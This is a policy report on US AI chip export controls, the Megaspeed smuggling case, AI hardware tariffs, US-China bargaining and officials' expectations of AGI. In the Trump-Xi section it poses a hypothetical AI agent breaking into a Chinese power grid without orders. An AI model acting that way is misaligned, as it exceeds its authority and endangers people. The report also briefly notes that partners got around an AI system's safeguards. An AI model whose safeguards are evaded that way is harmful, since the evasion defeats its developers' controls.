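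Whether a sale needs a license also depends on the destination and the customer. Nvidia can sell an H200 to a Japanese company without a license but needs one for China. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that can't receive American technology without a license, even when sales to their country don't otherwise require one. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) explains that BIS can privately impose the same requirement for a customer that isn't on the list by sending the supplier an "is informed" letter. BIS then judges each license application under a published policy. A presumption of denial means it will almost always refuse, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open.

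Enforcement is the hardest part, because chips are small, expensive and easy to resell. Nvidia usually sells to computer manufacturers, which sell servers to data centers, which rent them to other companies. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the company had built a system called Fleet Intelligence to check where its chips are, but that not every customer or country would accept it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

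### From the first controls to licensed sales

The first broad controls, in October 2022, restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing speed as the restricted A100 but slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection speed criterion, so the A800 needed a license too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limit. The H20 is slow at training but has fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models.

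| Nvidia chip | TPP | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | license required since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | no license needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | no license needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | presumption of denial |

In this period the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put security ahead of revenue, tightening the rules when Nvidia found a way around them. It went further with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in the last week of President Biden's administration. The rule let 18 close allies buy chips fairly freely and gave most other countries a quota, typically 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. It also required licenses to export the weights (the numbers a model learns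 in training) of the most advanced closed models. The rule was meant to stop China from getting compute through third countries and to keep the largest data centers in the United States and allied states.

American companies and several partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That decision gave more weight to American companies' market share. A country that can't buy enough American chips has a reason to buy Chinese ones, and its programmers will then write software for them.

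Policy on direct sales to China changed even more abruptly. In April 2025 the administration required licenses for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. By August the administration had agreed to grant the licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow H200 sales for a 25 percent share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved chips of that class to case-by-case review. Sales to China may not exceed half of an exporter's American sales of the same chip, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

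The limit on volume and the ban on the newest chips still serve security, but the government's share of revenue does not, because a fee does not make a chip less useful to a Chinese laboratory. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, which the same administration had treated as too dangerous to sell freely nine months earlier. Chips improved over those nine months, but by much less than a factor of seven.

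### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent remote access to chips that US export controls barred them from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model remotely on Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia.

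The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, which took effect on November 19. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The most detailed account is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

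The rule controls remote access by regulating the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data center is, and a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

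"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, which would draw roughly one megawatt, a thousandth of the power of a one-gigawatt data center. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 using about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with the same TPP as the H200. A cluster at the threshold would need five months to repeat that run. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented compute for ordinary business use and small models, but not enough to compete at the frontier from a single site.

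Several details make evasion harder:

- Data centers that work together over a network count as one, so an operator can't divide a large cluster among several buildings.
- The rule covers later changes of use. An owner who bought chips for local customers may need a license before renting them to a Chinese one.
- Many American export rules ignore a small share of US parts in a foreign product. This one applies to American chips even inside a foreign-made server.

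A Chinese company could still rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. That would work well for answering customers' questions, which separate machines can do independently, but badly for training a large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, but *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes no technical test for this exemption. The same chips can run a recommendation system or train a language model, so the operator may have to find out what its customer is running.

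Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS's claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal are contestable. So operators who thought they were following the rules could face penalties for past business.

The second main change requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department considers their risk of diversion "higher-than-normal", although none of them is under an arms embargo. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Washington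 has more power to punish American companies for violations, but the exemption also protects American market share. Stan adds that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

The rule also tightens checks on chipmakers. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC inside a Huawei AI product, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by telling manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip. They could overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS had approved the chip's designer or a trusted packager certified that the chip had too few transistors to be controlled. The new rule removes some of these options for unapproved designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.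 This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company in Singapore.

In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The government now restricts the chips used to train an advanced American model more tightly than the model itself.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is at the center of the largest public dispute over chip diversion. US officials began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it had sent restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026)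 relays this chronology from a government statement.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. The company reinstated him less than two weeks later. Some US officials suspect that she had ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang has said he does not believe he gave her confidential information. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the New York Times had reported that the Commerce Department's investigation stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments then treated the investigation as ongoing and promised to correct inaccurate information (*Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice*, Justice Department, 2026).

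On November 24 the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The rule cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule contains no finding that any diversion took place. The department can list a company on much weaker evidence than prosecutors need in court.

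Huang's account changed in early December. In a prepared statement for House committees on December 1, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the interview, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, he had agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment of smuggling, which he had long denied. He did not say that Megaspeed was responsible.

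Prosecutors made that connection on December 8. In March they had charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. An FBI official put the servers' value in the billions of dollars in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new indictment adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group acted partly for Megaspeed and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports allegations that Shao's companies hid who was ordering the servers and that replicas stood in for the real machines when American inspectors came.

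| Claim | Evidence by December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China | Huang said under oath that he believes it |
| Middlemen used fake servers to deceive inspectors | prosecutors allege it; Liaw awaits trial |
| Middlemen diverted chips for Megaspeed | prosecutors allege it; Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing |
| Nvidia knowingly sold to smugglers | no charge; Nvidia denies it |

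A Justice Department official told Newsweek on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The new indictment accuses neither of them (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. If so, the government suspected Megaspeed for about two years without formally telling Nvidia, its main supplier, to stop supplying it.

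### What the controls have done to China's AI

The controls should first affect how much compute China has. In May 2025 China had about a fifth as much capacity in AI clusters as the United States. That figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the new rule targets. The gap also reflects lower spending. Microsoft spent more in one year than Alibaba plans to spend in three, so China would probably have less compute than the United States even if it could buy chips freely.

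Chinese factories could not make up the difference in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had a reason to give a low number. Output has probably risen since.

Smuggling may have supplied a similar quantity. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, which would be 300,000 chips if each costs $40,000 including its share of the server. Nobody has publicly established how many of them went to China, but on these figures a single intermediary could matter as much to China's supply as Huawei's 2025 production.

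Despite the shortage, Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated around the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. Microsoft's estimate of less than 11 months is consistent with that. The strong Chinese models from 2026, such as Kimi K3, also give no sign that the controls have left Chinese developers far behind.

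A fivefold shortage of compute is consistent with such a small lag because AI improves so quickly. Training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms add a factor of about 3, so the effective total grows 13.5-fold. A country with equally good algorithms and a fifth of the compute would be behind by

ln 5 / ln 13.5 = 0.62 years

or a little over seven months. The close match with Epoch AI's figure is partly luck, since no company trains a model with its whole country's chips and Chinese developers also learn from American models. But the calculation gives a sense of how much the controls can achieve. If they doubled the shortage to tenfold, China would fall only about three months further behind. Three months matters a great deal if AI is about to take over its own development, and little if progress stays gradual.

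A compute shortage limits the use of AI more severely than the development of frontier models. If chips and models are equally efficient, a country with a fifth of another's compute can run only about a fifth as many AI agents, however recent its models are. The controls may therefore do more to slow AI's spread through China's economy than to keep Chinese laboratories from the frontier. That would hurt China's government, whose main plan is to put AI into every industry. Smaller, more efficient models reduce the damage.

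RAND's success rates don't apply to these controls because in its simulations the follower restricted the leader. The November rule is too new to have had much effect on China's compute or models.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Huang argues that American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad when the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt called that position "totally unacceptable" at the December hearing. A serious argument for it is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy slower Huawei chips and rewrite their software for them. They did so once they could no longer count on Nvidia, and each order gave Huawei money and experience. In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

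Supporters of the controls can answer that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. China set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. It also kept limiting foreign chips after Washington offered the H200. This weakens the case for selling, because Nvidia's chips can keep China dependent only if Chinese companies are free to choose them. Beijing can let in just enough to cover the shortage until Huawei catches up.

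Restrictions on chips and on chipmaking machines have different effects, although the two sides often argue about them together. Banning chip sales to China raises demand for Chinese chips, while banning machine sales limits how many chips China can make. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so Huawei can't quickly increase production when it gets more orders. A government could allow sales of older chips and still block the machines, which would reduce demand for Huawei's chips without improving the factories that make them. But Chinese laboratories would get far more compute in the meantime.

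The choice between strict and loose controls depends heavily on when AI will matter most. Suppose that under strict controls China gets 1 million advanced chips a year and becomes self-sufficient after five years, while under looser ones it gets 3 million a year and remains dependent for ten. Strict controls deny China 10 million chips in the first five years, but Washington loses its leverage five years earlier. If AI transforms the economy in those first five years, the strict policy is much better for the United States. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, the looser policy could be worth more, but only if Beijing let its companies stay dependent for that long, and its limits on foreign chips suggest that it would not.

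## Tariffs, export promotion and bargaining between Washington and Beijing

Tariffs can raise what American companies pay for imported chips, and the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. President Trump has made tariffs central to his economic policy, so his treatment of AI hardware is a good test of whether he puts tariffs or AI development first. By December 2026 he had mostly spared AI hardware from tariffs, although his administration was preparing a wider tariff that could cover servers.

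### Tariffs on AI hardware

Two laws give the Trump administration most of its authority to impose tariffs. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against unfair foreign practices. Both require an investigation first. Trump has relied on them more since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers.

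| Tariff | Rate | Effect on AI hardware | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232, advanced chips | 25% | covers a few chips; exempts large US data centers and six other uses | in force since January 15 |
| Section 301, Chinese chips | 50% | covers chips from China | in force, with a further tariff due on June 23, 2027 |
| Section 301, forced labor | 10–12.5% | exempts semiconductors | in force since July 24 |
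| Section 301, excess capacity | 10–40% | exempts chips and servers but not all power and cooling equipment | proposed |

The tariff on Chinese chips dates from a 2018 investigation, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). The forced-labor tariffs cover 60 economies that, in USTR's view, do not keep out goods made with forced labor. Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* notes that they began just as a set of temporary tariffs expired. Trump would have imposed tariffs even without AI, so the exemptions are better evidence of a response to AI than the tariffs are.

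The 25 percent chip tariff is narrow. Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), taxes only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500 or between 20,800 and 21,100, with matching limits on memory speed. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names two models, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The tariff does not cover Nvidia's newer B200, whose TPP of about 36,000 is above both ranges.

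The tariff was probably designed to collect the 25 percent share that Trump wanted from H200 sales to China. Those chips must enter the United States for testing, and the tariff is due when they arrive. Importers can normally reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules this out. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* likewise describes the tariff as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff may be a safer way for the government to take its share.

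Chips for American data centers are exempt if the facility needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A 20-megawatt center would need another exemption, such as the ones for startups and research. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the data center exemption with letting in $143.2 billion of computer processing units almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. But servers built around the B200 would have avoided the tariff without it. The exemption matters more as a precedent for the second phase that the proclamation describes, a broad tariff on chips and products that contain them.

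That second phase was still unsettled in December. The Commerce Department was due to give Trump a review of data center chips by July 1 but had not published one by late August, according to Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. The Free Press Journal reported that officials were then preparing a tariff that could cover servers, laptops and game consoles (*Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said a broad tariff would spare companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

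On November 25 USTR proposed a separate set of tariffs on 14 economies, which it accuses of building more factories than their markets need. None will take effect before hearings that open on January 25, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The proposal for Taiwan exempts complete servers, processors, memory and network switches, but *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) found that it exempts power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers only when they are for civil aircraft. A fan inside a finished Taiwanese server would therefore be exempt, while the same fan shipped to a server factory in Texas could face a 15 percent tariff. This would discourage companies from assembling servers in the United States, although the tariffs are supposed to encourage assembly there.

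Tariffs also raise the cost of electricity for AI. On December 4, new tariffs took effect on polysilicon, the material in most solar panels, and on the panels themselves. They include a charge of $0.38 per watt on finished panels, so a developer importing 100 megawatts would pay $38 million for that charge alone.

### What a server tariff would cost

A hypothetical data center costs $10 billion: $6 billion for imported servers, $1 billion for separately imported power and cooling equipment, and $3 billion for land, construction and American-made equipment.

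| Tariff | Added cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10 billion |
| 15% on power and cooling equipment | $0.15 billion | $10.15 billion |
| 25% on servers | $1.5 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Both | $1.65 billion | $11.65 billion |

The 15 percent increase from the server tariff is close to an industry estimate. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology lobby group CCIA, calculates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6 percent tax on data center construction. The burden grows over time because servers wear out or become obsolete long before buildings do. If the operator replaced all the servers twice at the same price, it would pay $4.5 billion in tariffs on $22 billion of spending, or about 20 percent.

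A company with a fixed budget would get 13 percent less computing power for its money. That would do little to delay the best American models. With effective training compute growing 13.5-fold a year, the delay would be

ln 1.15 / ln 13.5 = 0.054 years

or about 20 days. As with the chip controls, the larger cost would be in using AI, because the company could run 13 percent fewer agents. Companies could also move planned data centers abroad, which would keep the compute in American hands but outside American territory.

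CCIA estimates that the tariff would put at risk $180 billion a year in investment and output, about 0.56 percent of GDP, along with 474,000 jobs. The GDP figure is probably too high. If 75 percent of data center spending goes to imports, as Furman assumes, a $180 billion drop in that spending would directly reduce GDP by about $45 billion, or 0.14 percent. Neither figure includes what the unbuilt data centers would have contributed once running.

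A server tariff could still serve AI leadership in the long run. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war there could stop the supply. A tariff gives chipmakers a reason to build factories in the United States, and the promised exemption for companies that invest there gives them another. But a factory takes years to build, and a future president could repeal the tariff before the factory opens. Companies might also promise enough investment to win the exemption and then build slowly. Subsidies would encourage companies to build the same factories without making data centers more expensive, though at taxpayers' expense.

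The exemptions so far suggest that the administration ranks AI above tariffs when the two conflict directly. The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in six months, so a 25 percent tariff on all of them would have raised almost $36 billion if imports had not fallen. The administration gave up that potential revenue, although it may only have postponed the tariff. It has taken less care to exempt cheaper equipment such as fans and solar panels, even though a shortage of power or cooling can delay a data center just as a shortage of chips can.

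### Selling American AI abroad

The administration also wants other countries to build their AI systems on American technology. Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to promote "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data centers, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose a package and a market for it, and the Commerce Department chooses which proposals get priority for federal support.

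Packages suit countries that have money but few engineers, because one group of suppliers is responsible for making everything work together. They also make it harder to switch to a Chinese supplier later, since a customer would have to replace several connected parts. Federal credit makes the packages cheaper. A government that borrowed $1 billion for a data center at 5 percent interest with American backing, instead of 9 percent without it, would save $40 million in the first year.

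By August 27, 2026, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to the program but had not publicly named any priority packages, according to the Wilson Center. The Export-Import Bank had started a program called ExportAI, and the Development Finance Corporation, another federal lender, had described how it could finance data centers and power supplies. Neither had publicly committed money to a chosen package. The applications show that companies want federal help, but they are weak evidence of foreign demand.

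Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, has moved faster on diplomacy. At its second summit, in June 2026, 35 countries signed an AI Opportunity Statement. The talks covered the security of AI infrastructure, supplies of minerals and chips, cooperation on data, and common standards. The partnership's founding declaration of December 2025 is a political statement, not a treaty. Members say they will cooperate on secure supply chains, reduce risky dependence on single suppliers and protect sensitive technology, but they do not have to buy American chips, spend a set amount or lower any tariff. This helps explain why so many countries could sign.

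Partners have reason to worry about replacing dependence on China with dependence on the United States. In the same month as the summit, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced AI system, after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards. The security reason may have been sound, but a foreign hospital or bank that had built its work around the system could have lost access because of a decision in Washington that it had no say in.

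American trade policy adds to the uncertainty. Japan, South Korea and Singapore helped found Pax Silica, and all three are among the 14 economies facing the November tariff proposal. Singapore is also on the list of countries for which advanced chips now need a license. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the proposed tariffs would hurt American efforts to solve global excess capacity. The same problem arises with AI, because Washington is asking countries for long-term commitments while their access to American markets and technology keeps changing.

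Open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines, could ease some of these fears. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has linked these models to national sovereignty when promoting them to foreign governments. But open models also reduce Washington's leverage, because a country running an American one could switch whenever a Chinese one was better.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

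Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They were trying to preserve the truce they had reached in South Korea in October 2025. As part of that truce, China suspended its newest mineral controls. In exchange, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

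The Beijing and Washington meetings produced a new Board of Trade, a plan for tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods and an extension of the truce to January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The White House said the Board had started work in September, but China's Commerce Ministry said the Board first met on November 13. That was less than a week before the leaders met again, so the Board had little time to settle anything.

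AI safety was one of the easier subjects. In Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel does not limit what either country builds, so neither had to give up any advantage to agree to it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. The channel could still help if, for example, an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese power grid without anyone ordering it to. Washington could quickly explain that it had not launched an attack, though Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it.

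The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about Iran, energy, trade and getting China to buy more from American farmers. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm goods are much easier to agree on than AI and chip controls. A deal on agriculture could also help Trump in farm states after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Public remarks are weak evidence of what leaders discuss in private, but neither side announced a settlement on chips. The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the meeting.

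Less than a week later, USTR proposed a tariff on most Chinese goods that would be capped at 20 percent under the truce and rise to 40 percent if the truce fails, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). These rates would be added to tariffs of roughly 25 percent from Trump's first term, so an importer of $100 of affected goods would owe about $45 with a truce and $65 without one. About $30 billion of goods on the Board of Trade's list would be exempt from the new tariff. China's foreign ministry called overcapacity a "false issue" but did not threaten retaliation.

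Restricting rare earth exports is China's strongest response, since Beijing can still slow shipments through its older licensing systems. Beijing has suspended its harsher rules, and if the truce extension also covers those suspensions, they now end in January, just before the American tariff hearings.

### How a truce limits leverage

Sebastian Kranz, an economist at Ulm University, offers a simple way to think about such standoffs. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, models a country that threatens a trade crisis to win a concession. The size of the concession is

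x = ½ × (Lt − Lc)

where Lt is the political pressure that the crisis would put on the threatened country and Lc is the pressure it would put on the country making the threat. Suppose that a halt to trade in minerals and chips would create pressure of 60 in Washington and 40 in Beijing. Beijing could then win a concession worth 10. If stockpiles reduced the pressure on Washington to 40, Beijing's threat would win nothing.

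Nobody can measure political pressure this precisely, and a government that overestimates its rival's weakness may start a crisis by mistake. But the model explains why both sides use the truce to prepare for its end. The United States is stockpiling minerals and supporting refineries, while China is gaining time for Huawei and other chipmakers. The side that first replaces the supplies it gets from its rival will have less reason to keep the truce.

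A truce also makes leverage riskier to use, because the side that breaks it loses the other's concessions. Washington can't cut off all chip sales without risking its supply of magnets, and Beijing would risk the 40 percent tariff if it cut off magnets. Smaller steps are still possible, such as the November rule, which tightened Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries but left the path for licensed H200 sales open. Washington may have left it open as much to protect Nvidia's sales as to preserve the truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts regard the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the truce.

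### Import certificates for an AI economy

Most of the tariffs now under consideration would make sense even to a government that wasn't taking AGI into account. Kranz proposes a different system partly because he thinks AI could transform the economy. He wants governments to choose how much strategic production they need and let a market set the equivalent of a tariff. The idea extends the investor Warren Buffett's 2003 proposal to balance American trade with import certificates.

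Suppose that two countries each use one unit of 100 strategic products. The home country can make 30 of them more cheaply than its partner. Under free trade it makes those 30 for both countries, or 60 units in all, but its government wants at least 80. Each exported unit earns the exporter one certificate, each imported unit requires one, and the government auctions 20 more. Imports can then exceed exports by no more than 20, so

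home output = home use − imports + exports ≥ 100 − 20 = 80

Say the 31st product costs $1 more to make at home than abroad, the 32nd costs $2 more, and so on. Certificates would trade at about $10, enough to make the home country competitive in ten more products. It would export 40 units and import 60. Importers would pay $10 a unit, as with a tariff, and exporters would gain $10 a unit, as with a subsidy.

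If the partner secretly subsidized its factories, home importers would want more foreign goods and bid up the price of certificates until imports fell back within the limit. Output would stay at 80 or more without new negotiation. A fixed tariff can't adjust like this. In a version of Kranz's example where both governments set tariffs and subsidies on their own, at most half of the products cross the border. Governments could also require fewer certificates for imports from reliable partners.

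AI strengthens the case for production targets. If AI and robots did most of the work in strategic industries, factories could move more easily because they would no longer need a local workforce. A country that taxed AI heavily, or insisted that people keep control of important decisions, might then lose its factories to a country that did neither. A production target would let it keep its factories without giving up those policies. AI could also change production costs so quickly that any negotiated tariff would soon be out of date. Kranz argues that governments should plan for this future but does not claim that it is certain.

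Free-traders usually object that such a target wastes resources. In the example, the home country makes 20 units that its partner could have made for about $110 less. Consumers in the two countries get the same goods but together have about $110 less to spend on other things. Companies protected from competition may also improve more slowly, and every industry would lobby to be counted as strategic. Supporters can reply that a much richer society could accept some waste in return for security and control over AI. But if the main concern is raising revenue, a sales tax would do so with less distortion, because it applies to goods wherever they are made.

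The plan would also face legal and practical problems. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid limits on import quantities, and a WTO panel ruled against India for requiring carmakers to balance certain imports with exports. Exporters' income from certificates might also count as a banned subsidy. If the plan started small, for instance with rare earths, a dominant domestic producer might hold back output to raise the price of certificates. Kranz therefore recommends covering many industries at once, which would make a trial much harder to arrange.

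His guarantee also depends on governments measuring imports and exports correctly. Customs officers can count servers and magnets, but a company can rent thousands of AI agents from a foreign data center without anything passing through a port. If AI services became a large part of strategic production, governments would need a way to measure them before requiring certificates for them.

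## What American officials understand about advanced AI

Kranz designed his import certificates for governments that think AI could transform their economies. Few American officials have said they expect such a transformation, although many use AI every day and a growing number fear it. Their understanding is easy to misjudge because people often confuse four things: knowing about AI, expecting AGI soon, expecting large economic effects, and acting on either expectation.

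Any of these can occur without the others. A legislator may use a chatbot every day and not expect AI to have dramatic effects. A general may expect AGI within six years but think only about cyberattacks. An economist may expect AI to eliminate many jobs without ever matching human intelligence. A party leader may expect all of this and still not schedule a vote.

### Surveys of officials

There seems to be no representative survey of when American officials expect AGI and what they think it would do to the economy, but several surveys cover parts of the subject. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm Penta Group on how policymakers use AI. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked national security practitioners about AGI. Punchbowl News polled congressional staff about layoffs and legislation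 in *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) and *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

| Subject | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 2026 | 60% use it daily |
| Arrival of AGI | 111 security practitioners, April–July 2026 | median guess 2032; 80% expect it by 2035 |
| Layoffs at large companies | 85 senior congressional staff, November 2025 | 75% worry that they will spread |
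| A federal AI framework | congressional staff, spring 2026 | 11% think this Congress is likely to pass one |

Officials' daily use of AI is weak evidence that they understand it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a staffer for Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of the annual defense bill, including the time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna showed no embarrassment and wrote that "most staff use it".

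The survey of security practitioners is the best evidence on how American officials view AGI, which it defined as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. About 87 percent of the respondents had worked for the US government, half of those for ten years or more. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never follow AGI. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that, before 2050, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people.

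These respondents probably expect AGI sooner than most officials do. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, recruited them through professional networks, and 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, supported the project. The organizers sent 350 invitations, and in the extreme case where everyone who did not respond expected AGI after 2035, the share expecting it by that year would fall from 80 percent to about 25 percent. The respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is improving, so they evidently don't think their colleagues share their views.

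There is much less evidence on economic expectations. The security survey focused on threats, warfare and weapons, and respondents mentioned the economy mostly in written comments. Some hoped that AI would give people more leisure, while others worried about displaced workers. The congressional staff who worried about layoffs were answering a question that did not mention AI. Two thirds of them also expected a weaker economy within a year, which could explain their concern even if they were not thinking about AI.

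### What members of Congress say

Public statements give a rough idea of how many members of Congress take AGI seriously. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe (January 2026) used one AI model to search for every member's statements on AI and another to score them. About 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 others.

In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members, 30 percent of the next Congress, who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The difference between the two counts doesn't measure how far opinion moved, because a member can fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus without expecting AGI. Amram also used AI for the first round of grading and checked the senators more carefully than the House members. Neither count can be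 used to predict votes, because members sometimes express alarm about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

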